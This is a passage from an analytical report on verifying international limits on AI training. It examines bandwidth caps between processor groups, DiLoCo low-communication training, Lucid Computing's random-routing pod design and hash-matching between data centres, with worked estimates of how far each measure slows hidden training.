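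In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic put these limits first in a list of ten notable protections for model weights. They were still among the ten in the August report, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). But Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell how well the limits work. Neither the original announcement nor the February report gives the permitted rate.

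In its safety roadmap, updated in October 2026, Anthropic promises protections at least as rigorous as its current ones but doesn't mention bandwidth limits by name. It plans to run some of its inference in isolated environments soon. It has also built a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its live service come from a particular set of weights. This check would complement a limit on traffic volume.

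Anthropic's experience is evidence that a large commercial service can operate with some limit on outgoing data. It is weaker evidence that such a limit would work under a treaty, because Anthropic trusts its own equipment and wants the limit to work. The February report excludes state attackers and sophisticated insiders from the threats these protections address, and a state that runs its own cluster belongs to both groups.

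The two uses also call for different limits. A thief needs to move the weights only once and may be able to wait. At 1 megabyte a second, a one-terabyte model would leak in less than 12 days. Ordinary training exchanges a comparable amount of data every few seconds, so a limit too loose to prevent theft can still make such training impractical.

### Two servers and four processors

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a limit on traffic between groups of processors, using two servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each server had two A100s, an older NVIDIA processor. A single 100-gigabit Ethernet link connected the servers. A small program on each server read the server's traffic counters and sent the readings to a database, which raised an alert when traffic exceeded a threshold.

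In the imagined arrangement, the verifier would supply this program and propose a threshold. The prover would install it and vouch that it covered every link and that nobody had altered its reports. If the prover's service needed unusually high traffic, the two sides could negotiate a different threshold.

The training jobs continued training Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, and a smaller mixture-of-experts model. The inference jobs generated images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, five-second videos, and text from a 70-billion-weight model.

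| Job | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
| Text generation | about 10 kilobytes per second |
| Image generation | peaks near 700 kilobytes per second |
| Video generation | below 1 megabyte per second, with long gaps |

Based on these results, they proposed two alerts, one for traffic above 1 megabyte a second and one for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. They also proposed a hard limit of 1 megabyte a second.

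The measurements clearly separate ordinary training from inference, but they give less support for the choice of limit. The image service handled only one request every two seconds, so a peak of 700 kilobytes a second suggests about 1.4 megabytes per picture. At one picture a second, the service would exceed the limit. Even at the tested rate, an hour of traffic at the peak would total 2.5 gigabytes and trigger the hourly alert. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate of 1.4 megabytes a second for a busy rack serving text is also above the limit.

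A production limit would therefore have to rise with the number of processors in a group and depend on the kind of output they generate. An operator that sold images could reasonably ask for a much higher limit than one that sold text, and the higher limit would leave more room for hidden training.

### How DiLoCo reduces communication

A developer could try to stay under the limit by exchanging updates less often. *DiLoCo*, short for "Distributed Low-Communication" (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), introduced such a method for training one model on groups of processors with poor connections between them.

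Every group starts with the same weights and its own share of the training data. It then trains alone for a few hundred steps, using its fast internal links in the ordinary way. At the end of the round, each group subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The groups average these differences:

> average difference = (1 ÷ number of groups) × Σ (starting weights − group's new weights)

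Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and, after 500 steps, is 0.56 in one group and 0.52 in another. Subtracting each result from the starting value gives −0.06 and −0.02, which average to −0.04. Plain averaging would set the shared weight to 0.54. DiLoCo adds momentum, so if earlier rounds also raised this weight, the update raises it somewhat more. All the groups then copy the shared weights and begin the next round. The groups exchange only the net change over the 500 steps, not the gradients from each step.

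Douillard and colleagues tested this mainly on a model with 150 million weights, using eight groups that exchanged updates every 500 steps. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for training that used the same amount of computing and data but exchanged gradients at every step. Perplexity was only 2.9 per cent higher when the groups exchanged updates every 1,000 steps than when they did so every 50. The groups can also use different types of processor, and the method tolerates groups dropping out.

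The largest model in that work had 400 million weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin applied the method to the 8-billion-weight Llama model, with each server training alone for 500 steps at a time. Total traffic between the servers fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The traffic had been a steady 2 gigabytes a second, but now it came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, separated by long periods of no traffic. The alert detected these bursts easily because they were at least 150 times the threshold.

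### Detecting bursts and enforcing a cap

The alert worked against a prover who made no effort to hide, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their test a naive attempt at evasion. The software sent each update in a short burst, but DiLoCo doesn't require this, and a prover who knew the threshold would have reason to send the data more slowly. The monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds, so it could miss brief transfers, though the hourly total would still include them.

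A hard cap blocks traffic above the limit without anyone having to notice it. At 1 megabyte a second, moving the 10 terabytes of the ordinary training run would take nearly four months, compared with about an hour and a half at the speed in the experiment. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that the cap would keep forbidden runs from finishing in a reasonable time. That is convincing for ordinary training, but moving the 100 gigabytes of the DiLoCo run would take only about 28 hours.

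A cap restricts larger models more, because each update contains a number for every weight. The table assumes two bytes per weight and a limit that applies separately in each direction.

| Weights in the model | Size of one update | Time at 1 megabyte per second | Time at 100 kilobytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 gigabytes | 4.4 hours | 1.9 days |
| 70 billion | 140 gigabytes | 1.6 days | 16 days |
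| 671 billion | 1.34 terabytes | 15.5 days | 155 days |

These delays slow training less when the groups can usefully work alone for longer. At ten seconds per step, 500 steps take 83 minutes, so a group training the 8-billion-weight model would spend most of its time waiting for a 4.4-hour transfer. The longest interval Douillard and colleagues tested was 2,000 steps per round, which would take 5.6 hours. A group that could send one update while computing the next would then hardly have to wait.

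The 671-billion-weight model would need about 134,000 steps between updates to keep its processors busy in the same way. That is 67 times the longest interval in the DiLoCo tests. At this size the cap would be a serious obstacle, unless developers could also make the updates much smaller.

### How large a group can be

The cap delays legitimate work as well as updates. A server has to load a model before it can answer requests, and in the experiment loading one exceeded the limit. At 1 megabyte a second, a 70-billion-weight model would take more than a day and a half to load.

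Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest making an exception for occasional bursts, but DiLoCo also exchanges updates in occasional bursts. Their safer suggestion is for the prover to first copy the model to a server that the verifier trusts. That server would confirm that the model was approved and then send it to the processors at full speed. The verifier would have to check some content after all, but only for files that both sides had declared in advance.

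Choosing how many processors to put inside the limit is harder. The text model in the experiment ran on a single server, so the two servers didn't have to cooperate to answer a request. But DeepSeek's 22 servers had to pass large caches among themselves. A limit between individual servers would cripple a service like this, so the limit has to surround all the servers that work together.

Any group large enough to serve a leading model can also train one slowly. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that limiting traffic between groups does not restrict training inside one. Under the assumptions used earlier for the 256-processor unit, 128 H100s would need about a year to repeat DeepSeek-V3's main training run, while a rack of 72 Rubin processors would need about 80 days. To keep training slow, a limit on the number of chips in a group would have to fall as chips became faster, even if serving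 the latest models required more chips.

### What the experiment leaves untested

Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their version of the limit as "trivially spoofable" because the monitoring software runs on the prover's own machines. The software also monitored only the main network card and the links inside each server, so a prover could have sent data over a management network without affecting the readings. They estimate that an engineering team could install something similar in a couple of person-weeks. That makes it attractive as a voluntary measure within one country, but a rival state would have no reason to trust the readings.

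Separate hardware could make the limit more trustworthy. At about the same time, Amodo Design built a prototype that uses data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors, to limit the bandwidth of each tray of processors.

The tests were also small in scale. Two A100s in the same server exchanged data at about 32 gigabytes a second, roughly a twentieth of the rate possible in a better-equipped A100 server. None of the tests used a large serving system spread across many servers, the experimental jobs that take up much of a developer's computing, or scientific work such as weather simulation. Some of these jobs might exceed the limit without training a model. Larger tests would probably still show a wide gap between ordinary training and text generation, because training exchanges such large gradients, but they could easily change where the limit is best set.

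Some kinds of training also need much less communication than the pretraining that the limit is meant to prevent. LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, so its updates are small. Reinforcement learning is a bigger concern because most of the computing can go into having the model attempt many tasks, which is ordinary inference. A scoring system grades the attempts, and a training step makes the successful behaviour more likely. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave both methods to future work.

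### Could a stricter cap slow AI development?

Reinforcement learning is the main reason why Clymer, in the forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, is much more sceptical about bandwidth limits. After about a week of research, Clymer concluded that existing prototypes would probably do little to slow training. The post considers a limit of about 100 kilobytes a second for each rack, a tenth of the limit in the experiment. (Its summary table gives the figure as "100 Kb/s", which would normally mean kilobits, but the calculations use kilobytes.)

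Clymer derives this limit from Google's traffic. Google processed about 480 trillion text tokens a month with computing power equal to roughly 3 million H100s. If a rack has the power of 100 H100s, each rack processed about 16 billion tokens a month, or about 6,000 a second. At four bytes per token, the average is about 25 kilobytes a second, close to Clymer's figure of 20.

This is far below Sarbakysh and Moskvin's 1.4 megabytes a second. Clymer averages over all Google's processors, including any that were idle or doing other work, whereas Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume a rack running at full speed. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second might therefore slow the busiest text services, and it would rule out the image service in the experiment. Clymer thinks governments could securely install such a limit with a year's notice.

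Even so, the limit might not stop developers from training across racks. Clymer estimates that racks could train separately on different subjects for about four days at a time before merging their results. A link limited to 100 kilobytes a second can carry 35 gigabytes in that time. An update for a 671-billion-weight model would have to shrink by a factor of 39 to fit, and Clymer cites research in which updates shrank about a hundredfold with little harm. The two estimates come from separate lines of research, and it is not clear that both would hold at once in a very large model. If they did, the cap would be much less restrictive than the table above suggests.

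With reinforcement learning, a developer might need to send even less. Clymer imagines a developer that hides 5 per cent of its processors in secret data centres. Intelligence agencies have historically counted hidden military equipment with a median error of about 15 per cent, so 5 per cent could plausibly escape notice. The secret sites would calculate the training updates, while the declared processors would generate the model's attempts at tasks and appear to be serving customers.

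The developer would still have to send new versions of the model into the declared racks and get the most informative attempts out. Sending in a 3-gigabyte part of a model at 100 kilobytes a second would take more than eight hours, about 100 times the usual interval between updates. Clymer thinks reinforcement learning could tolerate the delay. The verifier could replay a sample of the outgoing answers, but Clymer estimates that current prototypes leave about 1 per cent of the output open to manipulation. That might be enough to carry out the attempts the developer needs, because training needs only the most informative ones.

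Clymer proposes three measures and expects that any one of them would make training with current methods impractical:

- The verifier could account for more than 95 per cent of the racks' computing or memory. It would rerun a sample of the declared requests, measure the resources they need and compare the total with what the racks can supply.
- It could have the racks' memory wiped every few minutes, before a secret model had time to arrive. The prover would fill the memory with data generated from an agreed seed, and the verifier would ask for random pieces to confirm that nothing else was stored there. An approved model could then return over a separate fast link.
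- It could replay outputs so precisely that less than 0.01 per cent of the traffic remained open to manipulation.

Wiping looks the least practical of the three, because Clymer says it would have to cover more than 99.99 per cent of a rack's memory. Cankaya's bit-exact tests and DeepSeek's deterministic software have strengthened the evidence for precise replay. In a later edit to the post, Clymer was more hopeful that replay and memory checks could be ready at short notice.

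The two analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they concern different rules. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ask whether a cap can distinguish large pretraining runs from serving customers, and their measurements suggest that it can for the usual training methods. Clymer asks whether governments could slow the development of more capable models by any method. A cap would be more useful for a treaty that only banned large pretraining runs than for one meant to slow progress in general.

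Clymer estimates that the stricter measures would delay developers for at least a year while they looked for new methods, but only if AI didn't greatly speed up that research. In its October roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems will dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Developers could also keep learning from small experiments. Clymer suggests that each rack could train its own small model every few hours, so only the results would need to travel over the capped connections.

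## Adding random routing to a cap: Lucid Computing's traffic-shaping design

DiLoCo works only if each group of processors can hold a complete copy of the model. If a model is too large for any one group, the developer must split it among several groups, which then have to exchange data for every token they process. Lucid Computing's 2026 design brief, *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, relies on this difference between models that fit in one group and models that don't. It aims to make it uneconomic to train a model much larger than those the processors are allowed to serve.

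The operator would divide the data centre into pods, groups of processors with fast links among themselves and a limited link to everything else. Each pod would be just large enough to serve the biggest permitted model. Lucid's example is a rack of 72 GB200 processors serving a model with 6 trillion weights, which is its estimate of the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable. A device on the pod's outside link would limit traffic to 1 gigabit a second in each direction, averaged over a minute. That is about 14 megabits a second per processor, whereas SemiAnalysis lists a 400-gigabit network card for each processor. A router would send each incoming request to a random pod from a group of at least 100, and pods could not contact one another directly.

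Lucid Computing's design mainly adds a random router to the capped link proposed by Scher and Thiergart, who hoped the cap would make large training runs about 100 times slower. A related proposal, *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, would have the operator prove that its work has a separable structure, which inference has and frontier training lacks. Lucid Computing would instead use equipment to impose the separation.

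As with a plain cap, the traffic can stay encrypted. If the two sides distrust each other's limiting devices, each can put its own on the same cable, and the stricter limit applies. The router is harder to duplicate this way, because both sides have to believe its choices are random.

### Setting the cap from the largest honest load

A pod can't usefully receive prompts faster than its processors can read them. Lucid Computing assumes that the 6-trillion-weight model uses 400 billion weights for each token, at two operations per weight, and that the rack runs at half its rated speed:

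> 360 × 10¹⁵ operations per second ÷ 8 × 10¹¹ operations per token = 450,000 tokens per second

At four bytes per token, this is 1.8 megabytes a second, or 5 to 6 with a generous allowance for formatting and retries. Images take up 50 to 150 bytes per input token, so image-heavy prompts could raise the load to 30 to 60 megabytes a second. The cap of 1 gigabit a second, or 125 megabytes a second, is at least twice that.

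Outgoing traffic is lighter. The company expects about 100,000 tokens a second, which it estimates at 1 to 2 megabytes. At Cankaya's 250 bytes per token, they would take 25 megabytes, still well below the cap. The calculation leaves out generated pictures and model loading. At the 1.4 megabytes per picture in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment, a rack could still send about 90 pictures a second. Loading a 6-terabyte model through the capped link would take more than 13 hours, so the operator would need a trusted loading server like the one Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest.

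Allowing for images means the verifier has to set a higher incoming limit. If a pod accepted only text, the limit could be about 12 megabytes a second with the same headroom, which would make forbidden training another ten times slower.

### How the router multiplies the delay

The forbidden model in the brief has 60 trillion weights, ten times as many as the permitted one. Training needs memory for gradients and running averages as well as the weights. Lucid Computing assumes a total of 8 bytes per weight, a low figure that favours the cheater. The model therefore needs 480 terabytes, which takes 16 racks at 30.5 terabytes each, including the slower memory attached to each rack's ordinary processors.

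The cheater would divide the model's layers into 16 stages, one per pod. Each token's intermediate results pass forward through the stages, and corrections pass back. Each token therefore requires two crossings at each of the 15 boundaries between stages, or 30 in total. Each crossing carries 16,384 two-byte numbers, or 32,768 bytes.

The router then sends most of these messages to the wrong place. Only one pod in 16 holds the stage that a message is meant for, so the sender has to transmit it 16 times on average, and the failed attempts use up the receiving pods' limited bandwidth. Dividing the traffic that training needs by the traffic that can usefully arrive gives the minimum slowdown:

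> slowdown ≥ (tokens per second without limits × crossings per token × bytes per crossing) ÷ (cap × share of pods that can use a message)

Without limits, each pod could process 12,000 tokens a second, so:

> (12,000 × 30 × 32,768) ÷ (125,000,000 × 1/16) ≈ 1,500

The cap alone slows training by a factor of about 94, and the router multiplies that by 16. If the cheater could compress the messages fourfold without harming the model, the total slowdown would fall to a factor of about 370. Lucid Computing notes that the compression results it cites come from fine-tuning models with at most 1.5 billion weights, so even fourfold compression is unproven for training a huge model from scratch.

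The figure of 12,000 tokens a second is probably twice too high. It is based on NVIDIA's rated speed with "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips half the multiplications because some weights are zero. Ordinary training doesn't use sparsity, and the rate SemiAnalysis gives without it is half as high. The correction halves the slowdown to about 750-fold, or 185-fold with compression, but it doesn't help the cheater finish any sooner. With fourfold compression, the capped links limit each pod to about 32 tokens a second however fast its chips are, so 10,000 pods would still need four years to train on 40 trillion tokens. The correction also halves the number of prompts an honest pod can read, so the verifier could halve the cap.

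### Changing the cap, the model and the memory

The table applies the formula to other cases, keeping the brief's figure for processor speed so that the results are comparable.

| Case | Stages | Slowdown without compression | Slowdown with fourfold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 trillion weights, 30.5 terabytes per pod, 1 gigabit a second | 16 | 1,500 | 370 |
| Cap raised to 10 gigabits a second | 16 | 150 | 37 |
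| Only the fastest memory used, 13.5 terabytes per pod | 36 | 7,800 | 2,000 |
| Newer GB300 rack, 37 terabytes per pod | 13 | 980 | 240 |
| Model with 12 trillion weights | 4 | 300 | 74 |

The slowdown is inversely proportional to the cap but falls more than fourfold when pod memory doubles. A pod with more memory can hold a larger part of the model, so each token makes fewer crossings and each message has a better chance of reaching a useful pod. Lucid Computing therefore wants operators to declare their local storage and inspectors to look for hidden drives, though drives are slow enough to cancel some of the gain from the extra capacity.

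A smaller model also needs fewer crossings, but the pods can process its tokens faster, and in the last row these two effects cancel. The slowdown in that row is lower only because of the better chance of reaching the right pod. The smaller model would probably also exchange fewer numbers at each boundary, which would reduce the slowdown further, but the row does not include this reduction.

### Who assigns pods to routers

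The factor of 16 depends on each router serving a mixture of stages. If the operator could assign the pods, it could put 100 pods that hold the same stage behind one router, and any random choice would then be correct. The slowdown would fall from 1,500 to about 94, or to about 24 with compression. Lucid Computing considers this the most important remaining risk and recommends that auditors assign the pods at random and reshuffle them periodically.

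After a reshuffle, a cheater who wanted matching pods again would have to reload each one through its capped link, which would take 30 to 70 hours. Weekly reshuffles may not be frequent enough, although the brief describes even these as a large burden on the cheater. If reloading takes 68 hours, 100 hours of the week remain for training, and the overall slowdown is only about 160-fold without compression. At that reload time, a reshuffle every two days would leave no time to train. It would be a small burden on an honest operator as long as all the pods served the same model.

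Most operators offer several models, however, so the router has to send each request to a pod that holds the right one. Grouping pods by model would give the operator back some control over where messages go, so auditors would need to know that the pods in each group held the same model. The router would also have to receive a whole request before choosing a pod. Otherwise, a sender could learn the destination before using much bandwidth.

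### Models small enough for one pod

The formula applies only to models that don't fit in a pod. Lucid Computing would use recomputation in a second phase to cover smaller models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within one pod. At 8 bytes per weight, a GB200 rack could hold everything needed to train a model with about 3.8 trillion weights.

The company says the router and the cap would still stop such runs from spreading efficiently across pods. That is doubtful for DiLoCo, because every pod needs the same averaged update. A message is therefore useful wherever it lands, and the router adds almost no delay. For a model with 671 billion weights, a 1.34-terabyte update would take three hours to pass through the capped link, and a training round of 1,000 ten-second steps takes nearly as long. A developer who could send updates during the next round would lose little time. If DiLoCo worked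 as well at that size as it did in much smaller tests, eight racks could then repeat DeepSeek-V3's main training run in about five weeks.

The design also leaves a gap for reinforcement learning. Lucid Computing's cap is 1,250 times as high as the one Clymer considered in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, so a secret training site could send a 3-gigabyte update to a declared rack in 24 seconds instead of more than eight hours.

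The design therefore suits a rule against pretraining models much larger than current ones. It would do little to stop developers from making models of the current size more capable.

### What operators would give up

Lucid Computing expects that honest operators won't notice the cap, but acknowledges that random routing would probably reduce performance, especially under heavy load. Performance would drop most for long conversations. In the DeepSeek coding sessions described earlier, a pod that still held the cache had to read only about 429 of an average 32,700 tokens. With random routing across 100 pods, the next turn would return to the same pod about once in 100 times, and otherwise a different pod would have to read all 32,700. Text that many users share, such as standard instructions, could still stay in every pod's cache.

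*KVCache wins you can see*, from llm-d, an open-source project for serving models across many machines, cites Claude Sonnet prices of $3.00 per million new input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones. At those prices, the input cost of an average turn would rise from 1.1 cents to 9.8 cents.

Tests that compare cache-aware routing with round-robin, which gives each server a request in turn, show a smaller but still serious loss. *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026) reports that cache-aware routing handled 2.9 times as much input on code generation and twice as much on business software. It made almost no difference on reasoning tasks, where most of the work is generating output. In a three-hour coding test on 16 processors, *Routing and Cache Retention for Multi-Turn LLM Inference* (2026) compared round-robin with a system that kept each session on one server and also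 chose more carefully which caches to delete. That system handled 161,218 returning requests, compared with 38,515 under round-robin. Only half the returning requests changed servers under round-robin in this test, while 99 per cent would change servers among 100 pods.

An operator with spare capacity might hardly notice the effect of random routing. *Compositional Performance Modeling of LLM Inference Clusters with Hierarchical KV Caching* (2026) found that keeping sessions on one server roughly halved the input that had to be reprocessed but changed total response time by little more than 1 per cent at low load. A busy operator would need more processors, not just more memory. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) concludes that larger caches alone can't make up for routing that scatters sessions.

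Letting a session stay with the pod that first received it would solve this problem, but it would also give a cheater the dependable route to a particular pod that they need. Lucid Computing suggests a smaller exception to random routing, in which an overloaded pod could signal that it should get no new requests for about ten seconds. This would still need limits, because a cheater could use the signal to steer messages.

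Pods could no longer run tools either. To search the web or execute code, a model would send the instruction out of its pod, and a program elsewhere would carry it out and return the result as a new request to a random pod. The company calls this the most burdensome requirement but expects ordinary text services to need only modest re-engineering. Researchers who debug code on the processors, install software as they go or read directly from data stores would have to change much more. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends strictly partitioned inference facilities for national security and emergency response. Those users have a strong reason to accept isolation, which would cost a commercial service money.

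### An untested design

Lucid Computing described the design as "not yet implemented or red-teamed". An AI research tool, which the company calls Claude/Fable Deep Research, generated the appendix that contains the cap and slowdown calculations. The arithmetic for 16 stages is easy to repeat, but the appendix labels the rule about misdirected messages a heuristic. It also cites the main text for a claim that training would be at least 100 times slower, but the figure there is 350.

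Lucid Computing has a commercial interest in the idea. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), the company sells verification and computing together, and will spend part of a $13 million funding round from November on a dedicated verification cluster.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project that includes a traffic limiter and random routing. A government-funded research institute will host the equipment and direct the attacks on it, using a test plan that Lucid won't review in advance. The results will be public even if negative, but none had appeared by early December 2026.

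The first version has only two servers with eight H100 processors each. Attackers can try to predict the router's choices, bypass it or exceed the cap. But a message sent at random to one of two servers reaches the intended server half the time, so the test can't measure the 16-fold penalty that the larger estimate depends on.

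## Training across several data centres: when the links between clusters carry the training itself

Lucid Computing's pods are not allowed to contact one another at all, and even a plain cap on traffic relies on honest groups of processors having little to exchange. That assumption fails when an operator openly trains one model at several data centres, because the links between them then carry the training itself. A reader of Cankaya's working paper asked whether its scheme would have to forbid such training, and suspected that it would, since the verifier couldn't be sure that data sent between sites didn't also reach unmonitored processors.

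Cankaya called training across several data centres a tricky edge case, because the links carry so much data and are hard to secure. He expected the coming generation of giant clusters to remove the need for pretraining across sites. If an operator insisted on it, each site could count as an island whose traffic must be explainable, and the verifier could sample the links between islands at random instead of recording everything.

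### Whether larger clusters remove the need

A single site can already do a great deal. Araujo and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, describe a network design from OpenAI's and Microsoft's largest training clusters that can join well over 100,000 processors with only two layers of switches. Microsoft's Fairwater data centre near Atlanta has the computing power of about 769,000 H100s, Epoch AI estimates. At the training speed assumed earlier for the 256-processor unit, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. That is roughly ten times the computing behind xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run to date according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

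Microsoft nevertheless designed Fairwater to work with other sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility, and describes a dedicated optical network that joins Atlanta to a sister site in Wisconsin. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that operators now need to train across regions, and that nobody had faced this problem before because nobody had reached this scale. These are Microsoft's claims about its own network, and neither announcement names a model trained this way. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the goal was to combine sites for a large training job, but that the same equipment would also generate data and answer users.

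Large models can be trained across distant sites. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion weights, on about 3,000 processors split between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Training ran at more than 96 per cent of the speed of a single-site run.

Larger clusters also create a new reason to divide a training run. When all the processors must finish each step together, one failure can stop the whole run, and more processors mean more failures. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. An ordinary run that could drop broken groups of chips spent 58 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 88 per cent for a run divided into eight independent groups. The eight groups could all be in one building, but because they rarely need to communicate,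 an operator has much less reason to keep them there.

Cankaya is therefore probably right that most developers could do without multi-site pretraining for now, but that doesn't mean they will. A verification scheme that banned it would block something that at least one large operator has spent heavily to make possible.

### How far low-communication training has scaled

The original DiLoCo experiments stopped at 400 million weights. In the newer version, each group of processors, called a learner, trains at its own pace and exchanges updates with a central program that doesn't wait for slower learners. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced the idea of dividing the model into fragments. The newer version uses 24, and the learners exchange one at each step, so the whole model goes across every 24 steps. This spreads the traffic evenly instead of in bursts.

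Google's team compared the method with ordinary training on models with 2, 5 and 9 billion weights. At 9 billion, the method averaged 68.0 on text tests, against 67.8 for ordinary training, and 55.3 on image tests, against 56.2. The method also matched ordinary training on mixture-of-experts models that use up to 3.8 billion weights per token.

Douillard reported in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026) that the largest model, with 12 billion weights, trained in four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. It trained more than 20 times as fast as it would have with conventional synchronisation over the same links. *Decoupled DiLoCo* concedes that this comparison is somewhat contrived, because a developer planning a large conventional run would reserve more bandwidth. The better evidence is that the distributed run was about as fast as the same method inside one data centre.

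A model with 671 billion weights is 56 times as large as that one, so its behaviour still has to be extrapolated. The gap is smaller if one counts only the weights used for each token, of which DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion. The method can also fail when developers leave out part of it. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion weights and let updates arrive up to five steps late, but exchanged the whole model at once instead of in fragments. Both runs broke down, one after about 500 steps and the other after about 900.

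A developer who stays under a bandwidth cap by spreading each update over the whole next round would apply it hundreds or thousands of steps late. Streaming DiLoCo recommends a delay of no more than five steps.

### The traffic for a 671-billion-weight model

At 16 bits per value, one update for this model takes up 1.34 terabytes. If two sites exchange it in both directions and each step takes ten seconds, the rate in each direction is:

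> 1.34 terabytes × 8 ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 1.1 terabits per second
>
> 1.34 terabytes × 8 ÷ 5,000 seconds ≈ 2.1 gigabits per second

The first figure is for an exchange at every step, and the second is for one every 500 steps. The table also includes the 24-step interval that Google used.

| Interval between full exchanges | Rate at 16 bits per value | Rate at 4 bits per value | One day's record at 16 bits |
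|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1,070 gigabits per second | 270 gigabits per second | 11.6 petabytes |
| 24 steps | 45 gigabits per second | 11 gigabits per second | 480 terabytes |
| 500 steps | 2.1 gigabits per second | 0.5 gigabits per second | 23 terabytes |

With eight sites passing pieces around a ring, each site would send 1.75 times as much.

Four bits per value seems to be about the lowest precision developers can safely use. In Google's test on a model with 2 billion weights, 4-bit updates raised the error by 0.09 per cent, but 2-bit updates raised it by 32 per cent. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated a long fibre link and found that a tiny network needed 5 bits per value when trained to completion. One bit was enough for a language model with 70 million weights, but Reddy tested only the early part of its training.

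Cankaya's first worry, bandwidth, therefore depends on the training method. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a text service running on 100,000 processors would send out about 320 gigabits a second, seven times as much as the 24-step exchange. A boundary device built for such a service could also hash the training updates, and the operator could keep them for a while. Only step-by-step training would clearly exceed the available storage.

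Future models will need more bandwidth. Epoch AI imagines a run that draws ten gigawatts from many sites and trains a model with 72 trillion weights. With ten-second steps, that model would need 4.8 terabits a second at the 24-step interval and 230 gigabits a second at the 500-step interval.

Operators are also building links with much more capacity than the table shows they need. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a system that joins data centres across 83 kilometres of fibre at 136 terabits a second, more than the outgoing capacity of a 256-processor unit's training fabric. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, mentioned a "petabit network" between neighbouring Fairwater buildings in the podcast interview with Nadella. If that means a petabit a second, recording even 0.01 per cent of the traffic on a full link would produce 100 gigabits a second, or about a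 petabyte a day. If an operator declares low-communication training, a verifier might do better to cap the link near the declared rate and record all the traffic.

Training that needs little traffic between clusters also makes undeclared sites easier to connect. The 12-billion-weight run needed only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, while a data centre the size of Colossus would send out about 600 gigabits a second in answers. An update sent to a hidden site would barely change the total volume, so the verifier has to know where the data went and what it contained.

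### Other traffic between sites

Copies of the model are the largest of the other legitimate transfers. A learner that joins late or recovers from a long failure needs the current weights and the optimiser's running averages, which together are three times the size of the weights. For the 671-billion-weight model, that is about 4 terabytes. Delivering this within 24 steps would require another 134 gigabits a second, three times the routine traffic. A verifier who based a cap on the average load would block legitimate recoveries.

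A finished model also has to be sent to the sites that will serve it, and Cankaya saw no reason why the scheme would prevent this. Once the verifier has accepted a model file, every later copy with the same hash is fully explained, however many sites receive it. The hard part is accepting the file in the first place, because the least significant bits of its weights can hide data unless the training is exactly reproducible.

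Reinforcement learning, which Microsoft lists among the jobs its network can spread across sites, sends data in both directions. One site generates attempts at tasks and sends them to the training site, which sends back new weights. If 100,000 processors generated 1,000 tokens a second each, at four bytes per token, the attempts would take about 3.2 gigabits a second. Sending back a full copy of the weights every five minutes would take 36 gigabits a second. The verifier can check the attempts by replaying them, as it can with answers to customers. Checking the new weights is harder because it requires replaying the training.

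Inference caches could also move between sites, but there is little reason to send them far. DeepSeek-V3 caches 576 two-byte numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, or about 70 kilobytes per token. For the average coding session described earlier, with 32,700 tokens, the cache would be 2.3 gigabytes and the text about 130 kilobytes. An agreement could allow only the text to cross and have the receiving site rebuild the cache, which takes some computing. Operators already tend to keep caches local. Microsoft's new Maia 300 system, for example, moves them between prefill and decode processors inside a single network, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026).

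### Matching hashes at the two ends

As a remedy, the reader suggested monitoring every authorised data centre and requiring the hash of whatever left one site to match the hash of what entered another. If site A sent a 56-gigabyte fragment to site B, A's gateway would hash it on the way out and B's would hash it on the way in. The verifier would compare the two hashes without seeing any weights.

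If the hashes match, B received exactly what A sent. If every outgoing hash matches one at a declared site, A isn't addressing updates to an undeclared site through its monitored exits.

The two gateways would have to hash the same blocks of data, even though equipment along the route may split, encrypt or resend packets. They would also need a rule for losses, because a block that the prover diverted would look the same as one that the link dropped. Operators build long-distance links to work 99.999 per cent of the time, which allows less than a second of failure a day, and the verifier could base its allowance for missing blocks on that figure. Reddy's tiny network lost little accuracy when 2 per cent of its exchanges failed, so an allowance based on how much loss training can tolerate would be far too generous.

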